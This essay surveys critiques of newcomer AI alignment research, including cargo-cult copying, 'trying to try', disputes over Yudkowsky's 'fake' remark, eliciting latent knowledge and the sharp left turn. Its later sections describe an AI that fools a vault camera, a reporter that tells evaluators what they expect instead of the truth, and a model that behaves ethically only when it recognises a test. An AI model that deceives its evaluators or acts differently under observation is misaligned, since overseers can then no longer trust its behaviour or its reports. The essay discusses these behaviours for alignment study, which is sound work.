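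The post also claims that voting pushes everyone towards the mainstream. Suppose that in a group of ten, each member votes for two papers: an obscure one related to their own interests and a famous one they have all heard of. The famous paper wins by ten votes to one, although it may not be the most useful choice for any of them. If groups everywhere do this, newcomers will all learn the same things and start from the same place. The post suggests that people instead start with how they themselves would frame the alignment problem. Most of them will fail, but together they will explore a wider range of ideas.

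The argument assumes that a new idea seems obvious to the person who has it, because it is a short step from things they know well, and strange to others, who don't know that combination of things. But jam-mosig warns that the same is true of delusions, and *AI-Doom* (2022), a sceptical blog post, says the same of a cult's beliefs. Someone working alone from their own starting point therefore still needs other people to check their idea, which is one reason jam-mosig tells readers to keep meeting.

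The commenters mostly replied with their own experience. One had read the famous papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce realistic images and are notoriously hard to train. In 2018 they missed a paper about which training methods work reliably, because it wasn't popular. They found it a year later in the references of a famous paper and spent a day or two reproducing its experiments. In 2022 they needed to turn one kind of medical scan into matching X-ray images. The public code for a well-known method fitted the problem exactly but was too unstable to use. Adding one component of that method to their earlier reproduction worked.

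So reading the mainstream papers did help the commenter, four years after the useful paper came out. But they had also rebuilt the experiments, which none of the four steps requires. They said they would love to join a reading club where presenters must reproduce the results without looking at the authors' code. They also conceded that collecting tools this way seemed less relevant to basic research like alignment.

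Other commenters disagreed about how much to read. One remembered the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advising new graduate students to try a problem for months before reading about it, and suggested ignoring some popular subfields. Another had tried working without knowing what others were doing, and usually ended up "reinventing the wheel poorly in slow motion".

The voting argument is plausible, but nobody in the discussion compared groups that vote with groups that don't. The replies give good reason to doubt that reading widely is itself the problem. Even jam-mosig makes an exception for Einstein, who studied a whole branch of geometry once he knew what he needed it for.

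### Two programs that didn't work

A newcomer's project can also fail for reasons unrelated to copying. In *Raemon's Shortform*, LessWrong moderator Raemon started a discussion about AI-assisted submissions that sound plausible but usually don't explain why the experiment should be interesting. A commenter there told two stories that help separate missing reasoning from missing know-how.

The first story is about a friend of the commenter's who was new to computer science. He wanted to draw lines across images so that an image classifier would make mistakes, and to have the computer find the best lines. His program drew each line from a few numbers, such as its width, length and angle, and then ran an optimiser, which adjusts numbers step by step to improve a score. The score here was the loss, a measure of the classifier's errors, which he wanted to increase. To adjust the angle θ, the optimiser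 has to know how a small change in it would affect the loss L. The angle affects the loss only through the image x, so the calculation has two parts:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

The classifier provides ∂L/∂x, how the loss changes when the pixels change. The drawing code had to provide ∂x/∂θ, how the pixels change when the line turns, but it didn't. Without that, the optimiser couldn't compute which way to turn the line, however long it ran.

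The friend was confused when the error rate didn't go up. He had stored his numbers in tensors, the format used by the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the commenter thought he had assumed that this was enough. PyTorch can use tensors to trace how each number affects the result. In his program, the tensors weren't used to trace anything back to the lines, and he could have drawn the same lines with ordinary numbers.

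In the second story, the commenter was learning about genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidate solutions and keep the best ones. They tried to reproduce a paper's results from its published outline of the code, and failed every time. They had thought random changes were enough, but when they eventually looked for a working version, they discovered that modern genetic algorithms also use momentum, which keeps the search moving in directions that have been working, and a schedule for changing the step size.

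Both programs ran and gave bad results, so the output alone wouldn't show who understood the method. Asking the commenter and the friend how their programs were supposed to succeed would have shown it. The commenter could have explained why keeping the best candidates should gradually improve them, while the friend would have got stuck at the step from the line to the loss. The commenter told both stories and came out better in them, but the two mistakes are different regardless of who made them.

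According to the commenter, the two authors also need different help. Someone who writes code to find simple concepts inside a language model, and posts a three-year-old result as new, only needs a summary of the work so far. Someone who turns a sentence into a list of numbers, pastes them into ChatGPT and asks how it feels about them probably needs a few computer science courses first.

Researchers often lack know-how even on supervised projects. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks describes a mistake he sees in almost every project he supervises. People train a model on conversations to teach it how to respond, but they train it to predict the whole transcript, including the user's questions. The remedy is to count only the model's responses when calculating the loss. Most of these researchers could presumably say what they wanted the model to learn and would see the mistake once someone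 pointed it out. They may also be copying a little, since predicting all of the text is the right approach when first training a language model, and they may carry it over without asking whether it still fits.

### Replication, beginner's work and fraud

In a replication, a researcher deliberately copies nearly everything to find out whether the result holds. Feynman wanted the psychology student at Cornell to do this before she changed the conditions for her rats. The charge of copying a paper's form doesn't apply, because the repeated steps serve a purpose that the researcher can state. Rebuilding an experiment from the text of a paper is a stricter test than rerunning the original code, since rerunning code that contains a mistake would repeat the mistake.

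A beginner's work can be clumsy, small or years out of date without being the kind of copying that the cargo-cult critique describes. A student who rebuilds a known result and can explain each step has made an ordinary start, even if the program doesn't work yet. The student should say that the result is known, but may not have been aware of it.

Fraud requires an author to know that a claim is false and want others to believe it. Someone who copies the form of a paper usually believes in the work, and every number in it may be correct. Decorative mathematics is harder to classify. Lipton's colleague knew that the extra equations were there to persuade reviewers, so an author who takes such advice hasn't misunderstood anything. If the equations are correct, the author hasn't stated anything false either. But the equations still only copy the form of a paper, because they don't make a claim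 precise.

Established researchers have this habit too. Lipton and Steinhardt thought newer researchers might be more prone to the faults they describe, partly from not knowing how earlier authors used a term. But they took their examples mostly from their own papers and those of established researchers, because a student would have found it harder to respond.

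## Acting the part of a researcher

The role-play charge is that people make each decision by asking what a researcher would do next, when they should be asking what would solve the problem. This charge is about a person's aims, whereas the copying charge is about a project, which a reader can often examine to test the charge.

"Role-play" is an informal name for this critique. Neither it nor "LARP" (live-action role-playing) appears often in published criticism of alignment work. Critics are more likely to call research "fake" or to say that the researchers are only "trying to try".

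Suppose two fellows, Ana and Ben, each spend a summer on lie detectors for language models, small programs that read a model's internal activity and flag statements the model seems to know are false. Ana wants to know whether anyone could rely on a detector with a future model whose answers people can't check. The detector would have to work on a model it wasn't built for, so she builds it on one model and tests it on another. Ben has noticed that in most recent papers, detectors are tested on a single model. Adding another is the obvious next paper, and he can finish it in ten weeks. They run the same code and get the same numbers. Their introductions are also much the same, because Ben has learned from other papers what an introduction should contain.

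Ben may understand every step of the method, so the charge of copying without understanding needn't apply to him. His aim might show only when something goes wrong. If the detector turns out to respond to the length of an answer, Ana has learned something about her question, while Ben may see a ruined paper and look for data that hide the problem. But he may also report the flaw in full because good researchers do, and the more closely he imitates them, the harder it is for an outsider to tell his aim from Ana's.

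A researcher's aim matters more in alignment than in many other fields, where it would hardly matter if the paper were just as useful. An engineer who cares only about promotion still has to build a bridge that stands up. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test, so more depends on which questions they choose and when they abandon a project, and their aims affect both.

### Lab coats and passwords

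The idea goes back to essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for a general audience, long before the fellowships existed. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment.

Yudkowsky's essay *Science as Attire* (2007) starts with the X-Men films, in which a mutation lets the character Storm throw lightning bolts. A real animal would need organs to generate the electricity, protection against it and a brain able to aim it. All of that appearing in a single generation would refute the theory of evolution, yet the films use the word "mutation" to sound scientific. Yudkowsky thought that many people who believe in evolution use the word in much the same way, "like wearing a lab coat", to show which group they belong to. His test was to ask what a belief rules out, so someone whose idea of evolution doesn't rule out Storm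 has learned only the vocabulary.

A companion essay, *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, describes a teacher who shows the class a metal plate beside a radiator and asks why the side facing away from the heat is warmer. A student remembers that the teacher has been talking about conduction, convection and radiant heat, and guesses, "because of heat conduction?" But conduction should make the near side warmer. If the student had used the idea to predict anything, they would have noticed that it didn't fit and perhaps reached for a thermometer. Yudkowsky said the student had no hypothesis about the plate and was only trying to guess the answer the teacher wanted. He had done the same at nine, when he was proud of knowing that light was waves but had no idea what a physicist meant by "wave".

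One reader objected that the student does have a proper belief, but about the teacher. Given how schools award marks, guessing is rational. The same defence works for Ben. If fellowships select people partly by their papers, he may have correctly worked out what the selectors want, and some of the blame belongs to the selection process.

A teacher can tell a student that a guess is wrong. Yudkowsky argued that without a teacher, people can go on believing for a very long time that a password explains something. Alignment researchers are closer to that situation than most scientists are.

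### Trying to try

Those two essays are about belief. *Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies a similar idea to effort. Someone who sets out to flip a switch looks for the plan most likely to flip it, while someone who sets out to *try* to flip it aims only to have a plan that might work. The first plan they think of will do, even if its chance of success is tiny. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket with the dollar left over from lunch. They can consider this their best effort with the resources available, provided they don't examine closely what they counted as available.

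He accepted that every plan can fail. His complaint was that people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have done their best than that they will succeed, so anyone who aims only to do their best will stop too early. In the example of the fellows, Ben's goal is to have done some alignment research, and he will certainly achieve it.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that limited effort is often right. He had tried to become both a historian and a mathematician, and succeeded only at mathematics. He could have given up sleep to save his history career, but thought that would have been dumb. This is a good defence of many newcomers, because a ten-week fellowship is partly a way to find out whether they are suited to the work, and they can't know beforehand whether it deserves their full effort.

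Armstrong also rewrote the *Star Wars* scene that Yudkowsky had begun with, in which Yoda tells Luke Skywalker not to try to raise his sunken ship but to do it. Armstrong's Luke says he will try the Force, and if that fails he will use a lever, then build a crane, then look for another way off the planet. He keeps changing his method because he really wants to leave. Another commenter pointed out that this Luke would have his ship but would have learned nothing about the Force, which was why he had come. People on a training programme are similarly supposed to learn how to do research as well as solve a problem, so asking what a researcher would do next is sometimes the right question for them.

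### "Mostly fake or pointless or predictable"

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited people, nearly all of them anonymous. The transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community, he said that almost everybody was avoiding the real problems, and that beyond a few exceptions he saw a vast amount of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

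The exceptions included Paul Christiano, who was at least trying to come up with foundational ideas, though Yudkowsky thought they were all wrong. Another was Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks and who Yudkowsky thought would get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky praised some work by Armstrong and by people who had been at MIRI.

He attributed this to people liking projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, a preference he said "rules out all real research at step 1". That goes too far, because researchers can know that a project will produce a paper without knowing its result. Wen and colleagues, for example, could have written a paper whether or not training made their models better at convincing people of wrong answers. But his criticism does apply to projects that would produce nothing publishable without the hoped-for result.

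The adjectives also need different evidence. Anyone could test whether work is predictable by asking Yudkowsky to write down his predictions for some experiments before they are run. Calling work pointless requires a view about what would help, and calling it fake requires knowing something about the people doing it. Yudkowsky gave no evidence about those people in the chat.

### An angry reply and an apology

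Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had mentored newcomers, replied in a comment he labelled a rant. He took Yudkowsky to mean that nearly everyone in the field was faking it. In his view, some of the earliest thinkers on alignment had followed their own fascination with abstract mathematics, made little progress, and then decided to "call everyone else fakers". He thought most people in the field tried harder than MIRI ever did to explain why their research should matter. He had also heard from researchers who felt Yudkowsky had dismissed their results as trivial, although everyone else, including the authors, had found them surprising.

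Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Shimi had misread the sentence, because Yudkowsky had said "fake or pointless or predictable", and these mean different things. According to Bensinger, the main claim was that all the work so far, including MIRI's, fell far short of what was needed. Another commenter thought Shimi's reading was understandable, even if it was wrong. A sincere approach that won't work is normally called "unpromising" rather than "fake". Yudkowsky had also praised one group's work elsewhere as "nonfake", which would be an odd compliment if he thought most work met that standard.

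Shimi later apologised for being "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He now thought Yudkowsky had meant something much closer to the 2008 essay, that researchers were trying to try to align AI instead of trying to do it. He still wasn't sure he agreed, but said that people could at least discuss this version. It doesn't imply that anyone is lying, because Ben could believe every word of his introduction and still be trying to try.

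In another comment Shimi described his correction differently. He had read the dismissal as saying that people were only pretending to care about alignment, when it meant that their work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution much closer. The second claim is a complaint about the work rather than a charge of role-play, since someone can try as hard as possible and still get no closer. Much of the argument in 2021 came from people moving between these two claims without noticing.

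Some readers thought Shimi had conceded too much. One later wrote that the apology was unhealthy, because calling people's work fake lowers their standing and anger was a reasonable response. Whatever Yudkowsky intended, "fake" is a poor word for weak effort, since most people will hear it as an accusation of dishonesty.

### Are researchers misleading their funders?

In 2024, a commenter made something close to that accusation under a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argued that most of the field had settled for problems that are easy to make progress on. The commenter said people had been more honest five years earlier. They would admit that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and seek funding for it because it was vaguely related to AI safety.

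The commenter then asked whether funders knew where their money was going, and suggested that more than 90% of what they gave to prevent an AI catastrophe (a figure marked "citation needed") went to people who didn't seriously claim that their research would plausibly help. The commenter argued that if funders didn't know this, deception by the researchers should be one of the leading explanations, but left open whether the deception was deliberate.

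Their opponent flatly disagreed. Nearly all the alignment researchers this person knew did claim to be working on the main problem, and about 90% were doing work that looked useful for it. The opponent gave the well-known safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and ARC as examples. The opponent also argued that these researchers were clever and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help.

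Both sides were estimating from people they had met. The denial is also weakest for newcomers, since its author said it covered only the people nearby and that things might be very different in academia or "MATS-land". A third participant had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, and said the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. This sample is larger, but it doesn't show why people chose that work, and someone can choose a tractable problem for a good reason.

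To support the accusation, someone would have to show that researchers told funders one thing and believed another. They could compare grant applications with what the same people say in private, or ask funders what they thought they were paying for. Nobody in the discussion had done this. Researchers who promise a modest study of present-day models and deliver one don't mislead anybody, even if the study doesn't help align superhuman AI.

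### Turning the problem down

TsviBT, a LessWrong writer who has done research at MIRI, gave more practical advice in a 2025 post for people who want to work on the hardest parts of alignment. Such work is less likely to attract funding, mentors or collaborators, and many people may reasonably decide against it. TsviBT would prefer them to tell themselves that they don't want to make those sacrifices than to take an "adjacent-adjacent job" and talk themselves into believing that it addresses the hard parts. TsviBT thinks such self-deception is bad for the person and makes it harder for everyone else to see what the field is working on.

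Under this advice, a job can be valuable without being called alignment research. In the comments, TsviBT said that most current work barely counts as alignment research, but that this "isn't a knock on it". TsviBT added that some of it was good research, and that work that helps other people understand the risks might well matter more at present than alignment research itself. A newcomer who builds evaluations can follow the advice without changing jobs by describing the work only as measuring today's models.

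TsviBT also told readers who wonder what alignment research is like that it isn't like any one thing, because the few people who do it work in very different ways. If this is right, the question "What would an alignment researcher do next?" has no answer, and a newcomer who asks it will probably end up imitating whoever publishes most.

A commenter pointed out that the ability to do original work on the hard parts of alignment is almost impossible to see from outside, and perhaps even for the person who has it. People seem to be able to prove themselves only by first rising through ordinary technical research, which means playing the part for years. TsviBT agreed that this was a big problem and didn't know how to solve it. TsviBT had suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some other job and work on the problem from scratch for five hours a week. It may have worked for a few who ended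 up at MIRI, but TsviBT guessed that people more often adopt the opinions of the place where they work.

Self-persuasion can begin honestly. Someone can take a job knowing it is only loosely related to the main problem, and two years later sincerely believe it is central.

### Could an accused researcher disprove it?

It is hard to see how an accused researcher could rebut the charge. If Ben gives good reasons for his project, the critic can say that he learned them as part of the role. Wentworth argued similarly in his post that people who flinch from hard problems will find a new rationalisation whenever they are argued out of one. If he is right, a critic who fails to persuade someone can't infer from that which of them is mistaken.

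The person who denied the accusation about funders suggested a way around this. People might resist being told that their own project is useless, but it would be surprising if they also rejected sound arguments against everyone else's useless projects. A critic should therefore be able to persuade researchers who have no stake in the work. Another commenter replied that a distorted belief can spread, so someone attached to one method may also misjudge related ones. That could happen, but if a critic says this about everyone who disagrees, the charge becomes impossible to refute.

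A researcher's past decisions are better evidence of whether they are playing a role than their present explanations. Role-play doesn't easily explain why someone would drop a publishable project because it had stopped bearing on the problem, or, like Armstrong's Luke, switch to an unfamiliar method when the familiar one failed. The charge is hardest to test on newcomers, who hear it most, because most of them have had few chances to make such choices. A mentor may have chosen the project, and the programme ends before anyone finds out what the fellow would have done next.

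### Whether it applies to the critics

Readers have made this criticism of Yudkowsky himself since at least 2008, when a commenter on *Trying to Try* noted that Yudkowsky had said he wasn't ready to write code for a general AI. The commenter wrote that someone who never tries to build one can't succeed, but can't fail either.

When a participant in the 2021 chat asked what he would have everyone work on, he first answered "I don't know", and later asked what other people were supposed to do when he wasn't sure what to try himself. This makes his criticism less useful to a newcomer looking for direction. But he was admitting that he had no good plan instead of persuading himself that an easy project would do.

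A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, recalls that MIRI spent years planning to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team and possibly only one philosopher, and cites this as an example of bad strategy. If the commenter is right, trying hard isn't enough, because MIRI was plainly trying to solve the whole problem and still chose a poor plan.

Critics also disagree about who is really trying. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar complaint about the field but is sceptical of Christiano, one of the few researchers Yudkowsky exempts. It expresses respect for his earlier work but describes his newer research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", and expects progress to come from experiments, as it usually has in deep learning. Another forum critic says that alignment theorists use words such as "pre-paradigmatic"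 and "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from any test. These critics think the abstract theorists are the ones acting a part. Each critic's judgement of who is serious closely follows their own view of the problem, which suggests that many accusations of role-play are really disagreements about what would work.

### What newcomers hear

Shimi also wrote in his rant that, as a mentor, he had to explain again and again to stressed newcomers that they didn't need to master decision theory or model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. He described three people he had mentored who could think well about alignment but believed they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute anything. In his apology, he said that people better suited to experiments often respond by not doing alignment at all. He admitted they might be right to question themselves, but it had always seemed to him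 a waste.

Three people are too few to show how common this is, and Shimi was angry at MIRI when he first described them. The mechanism is still plausible. A researcher with ten years of results can dismiss the word "fake" because they have other evidence about whether they belong in the field, which someone in the second month of a fellowship may not have.

Bensinger defended harsh judgements of the field as a whole, arguing that many sciences are unhealthy partly because their members feel they can't say so. He thought unsolicited attacks on a particular researcher's work called for more caution. This distinction is sensible, though a newcomer who reads that most work is fake will wonder whether theirs is included.

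Newcomers can also respond to this criticism by acting the part of someone who questions assumptions. TsviBT warns about people who hear that they should question assumptions and immediately ask what alignment even is, or alignment to what. TsviBT thinks these are important questions without good answers, but that people often ask them because it is the easiest way to appear to question something, and that this lets them avoid what a more experienced researcher is trying to tell them.

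## What it means to miss the hard parts of the problem

A newcomer can understand their methods, care only about solving the problem, and still spend a year on work that turns out not to matter. Critics who make the third charge say this is the usual outcome, because most projects miss the hard parts of aligning superhuman AI. These critics disagree about what the hard parts are, but two of the best-known candidates are eliciting latent knowledge and Nate Soares's claim that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

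### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the ELK problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so an AI does. For each plan the AI considers, a component called the predictor calculates what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People judge how good such videos look, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly.

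Suppose one plan stops the robber at the door, and another lets the robber leave with the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. Both plans end in a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so anyone who sees only the video has to rate them the same, even though only the first plan keeps the diamond safe.

Extra cameras would make the trick harder. Christiano and colleagues thought adding them was a good idea but didn't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also thought it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

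Their alternative was to ask the AI what happened. The predictor can only predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robber has gone if its internal calculations represent, in some form, that the camera will stop showing the real room. They imagined adding a component called the reporter, which would use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they were sure of the answer, and hope it also answered honestly in complicated ones.

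At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has calculated about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
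| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The robber takes it and clumsily blocks the camera | Obvious tampering | "No" | "No" |
| The robber takes it and fools the camera completely | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can be sure of the answer in every case except the perfect theft, so they train on the other cases, where both reporters score perfectly. Adding perfect thefts to the training data wouldn't help, because people would label them "Yes" and mark the direct translator wrong.

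Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong. A direct translator matches 990 of their labels, while a human simulator that has learned to predict their errors matches all 1,000. Training that rewards matching the labels will then select the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that training would produce a human simulator. They found it plausible that honest answers would come more naturally, since the predictor already models the situation. But they kept looking for coherent stories in which a training plan fails, and they didn't count a plan as a solution while any such story remained. Someone who thinks this standard is too strict can accept everything in the table and still expect the problem to matter less in practice.

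*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. An honest AI reports its own best guess about the diamond, but training can only reward answers that match the evaluator's best guess. If the two guesses are the same in every training case, an AI that always reports its own guess and one that always reports the evaluator's earn the same reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, reporting the evaluator's guess earns more, so every AI that earns the maximum reward is dishonest.

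The theorem covers training that treats all equally capable AIs alike and judges them only by their behaviour. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, such a method can't guarantee an honest AI if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere, though it might produce one by luck. Friedl and colleagues don't rule out methods that look inside the model, and suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. They also made the problem easier by assuming that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In the 2021 version of the problem, the predictor might have no concept of a diamond in a vault, only a record of what is at each point in space.

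These results give a definite meaning to missing a hard part. A newcomer who trains people to rate videos more carefully may make a useful improvement. But however careful the raters are, there could be a theft they can't detect, and in that case their ratings won't distinguish the two reporters.

### Capabilities that outrun alignment

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described a different hard part in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will extend to a wide range of new areas, but that whatever made it behave well until then won't carry over in the same way. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

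His main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced an intelligence that also turned out to be good for mathematics and engineering, which no ancestor had needed. But the aim of leaving descendants didn't carry over, and people used their intelligence to invent birth control.

Soares expects the same of AI for two reasons. Plans based on false beliefs about how things work fail, which gives a system reason to correct those beliefs, but having the wrong goal doesn't cause such failures. He also expects many of an AI's gains to come from outside its training, much as people get most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, so developers would have no training step at which to correct the goal.

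Soares went through about ten research plans and asked whether each would help with a system that had made this turn. He wrote most of the post as imaginary conversations with the plans' supporters. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans and hadn't shown most of the conversations to the people concerned, and he stressed that he admired them all for trying.

Soares thought several plans assumed that the hard part of the problem was already solved. One was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at anything, even at making as many diamonds as possible, and that "truth" is much harder to define than "diamond". Another was to give feedback good enough that each step of training would make a system both more capable and better behaved. This works only if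 the system's abilities come from the training.

He made a similar objection to ELK. A reporter trained on an AI's present concepts might stop understanding the AI when it invents new ones. If the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, someone has to keep it honest through the same change.

Other plans tried to avoid the problem. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which would be dangerous alone, and Andrew Critch sought political agreement among the companies. Soares was glad people were trying such things, but he expected the services to be either too weak to matter or general enough to raise the same problem.

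Stuart Armstrong's group had trained image classifiers to detect when their training left two possible interpretations of an image, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD" written on it, and to prompt a person to choose the intended one. Soares called this worth doing but couldn't see how it would help people direct a far more capable system. He strongly supported interpretability research, though he thought the researchers had set themselves easier goals than the one that mattered. The plan he liked best was John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent system would find useful, which might let people recognise those concepts in an alien mind. Soares doubted the plan would succeed but thought success would solve a big part of the problem.

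A newcomer who spent a year on the vault problem could hear from ARC, Christiano's research group, that the work addressed a core difficulty, and from Soares that it assumed that difficulty away. The criticism that research misses the hard parts is therefore incomplete until the critic says which parts those are.

Soares's hard part is also difficult to test. He wrote that he didn't expect much more evidence before the turn, so a well-behaved model counts for little against his view. His opponents think it should count for more, and one argues that today's systems show artificial intelligence can look more like a multitude of humans than a ruthless optimiser, which earlier pessimists hadn't predicted. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who shares some of Soares's taste for theory, grants in his 2026 essay *What just happened* that Christiano was right to expect a much slower takeoff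 than Yudkowsky did. Slower progress gives people more chances to notice the kind of change Soares describes, but doesn't rule it out.

### The argument in steps

Soares wrote that most new people in alignment end up on research that seemed to him doomed, mainly because its stated goals had little overlap with the tricky parts. At worst, he thought, they did work that made AI more capable, with "a thin veneer of alignment research". He called this a subjective and perhaps unfair impression. The reasoning behind it, which other critics share, goes roughly like this:

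1. Superhuman AI will raise difficulties that today's systems don't.
2. Research that doesn't touch those difficulties won't remove them.
3. Most newcomers' research doesn't touch them.
4. So most newcomers' research doesn't help to solve alignment.

The premises don't quite support the conclusion. Research could leave a difficulty untouched and still help, for example by giving other people the time or tools to remove it. To establish the conclusion, a critic also has to rule out this kind of indirect help.

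### Are the difficulties absent today?

Some experienced researchers expect a break between present systems and superhuman ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in an interview that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

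The objection is that weaker forms of these difficulties have already appeared. Wen and colleagues found that training made models better at convincing hurried judges of wrong answers, which is a mild version of the vault example.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a more recent case. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on the model Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour, although the DeepMind team doesn't think so.

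Researchers had predicted this problem for years but hardly saw it in real models before 2025. Now they can experiment on it, so the premise is too strong if it means that nothing today resembles the hard parts. A critic can still make the weaker claim that these problems will look different enough in superhuman systems for present remedies to fail. In Anthropic's case, for example, the researchers could tell that the model had noticed the test, but they may not be able to tell with a more capable model.

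Commenters on *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argued over whether trial and error could bridge this gap. One said every major branch of science since the 18th century had grown by trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with theory usually coming later. Another replied that an experiment on an uncontrolled superintelligence might be the last one anyone runs.

The example they examined most closely was the nuclear reactor. Physicists built experimental piles of uranium from 1939 to 1941, before they had a full theory of reactors, and had to measure how many neutrons each fission released because they couldn't calculate it. But they knew the reaction would grow exponentially if each fission led on average to more than one other, so they knew what to measure and when to worry. Alignment researchers have no agreed number like this, so they can't say how close a current experiment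 is to the conditions that Soares fears.

### Can research help without touching them?

Modest work could help by making AI systems safe enough to do the harder research. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* called such systems a significant part of their optimism and a major reason their own work might not matter in the long run, but thought this delegation could fail in many ways. An AI could produce alignment research that convinces its human readers but wouldn't hold for later systems. Readers who can't tell the difference are like the people watching the vault's camera, so a plan meant to avoid solving ELK may first need some progress on it.

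In 2025, Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about the wider question in the comments on the interpretability post. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it was giving up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would choose problems that seemed important for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on tasks that current models already succeed or fail at.

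Ngo was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had the theories. He also said that a generation of safety researchers had adopted a "marginalist" mindset. His examples included evaluations, scenarios of the future, models of misalignment, forecasting, frightening demonstrations and proposed laws. He wrote that whole areas of the field weren't "even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment", and it looked to him as if everyone had given up.

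Shah asked him to acknowledge that some people really believe such approaches can greatly reduce the risk. Shah thought the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He listed several kinds of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He added that people might not be able to tell beforehand that this work had solved the problem.

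Ngo then said that "marginalist" had probably been a mistake, because it ran together different complaints. He divided the field's work into three kinds:

- **Political work** no longer tries to make models more aligned, and has its main effect by persuading politicians or company leaders. Ngo said this was what his list had been about.
- **Engineering-type work** tries to make models more aligned by practical methods. He put nearly all of Shah's examples here.
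- **Science-type work** could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and people would know in advance if it had succeeded. Ngo wanted more of this.

Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science, and Ngo agreed that he should be careful with the word. The division is still useful because it separates the claim that evaluations don't align anything, which many evaluators would accept, from the claim that practical work on alignment won't succeed. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had drawn a similar line by classing ARC's evaluations as governance work that buys time, while expressing great enthusiasm for them.

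Ngo also said he did not believe that everyone will die unless someone first understands intelligence, and he put the chance of disaster below 50%. He thought people's contributions could be reliably good only if they were attempting something principled. Practical work might reduce the risk, but that would depend on luck, and the work could also do harm. Only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models by their internal workings, seemed reliably good to him.

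Shah found this combination odd. If the outcome is uncertain, he argued, we are probably on the steep middle part of an S-shaped curve, where many improvements would each raise the chance of success. Practical work should therefore be very valuable. He could think of exceptions, such as a 70% chance that things will go well almost whatever people do and a 30% chance that they will go badly almost whatever people do. But he doubted that many people believe something like this.

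Ngo conceded several points about his wording. He changed "almost the entire field" to "most of the field", and clarified that he wasn't mainly criticizing the DeepMind team. He thought he had been treating practical researchers as people who had given up, when he should have said they had given up on the most fundamental aspects of the problem. He also thought Shah had believed him to be more pessimistic than he was. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios were on Ngo's list, objected that his group was making ambitious plans to solve nearly all the problems, and Ngo again regretted the word "marginalist".

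Ngo's view did not soften after these corrections. In *What just happened*, he argues that researchers used loose arguments about impact to justify work that mostly made AI more capable, and that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is reliably good for the world. His examples come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so they are much stronger evidence about powerful institutions than about someone on a first fellowship. They also illustrate a harm that the four-step argument leaves out, which is that work on an easier problem can make the hard one more urgent.

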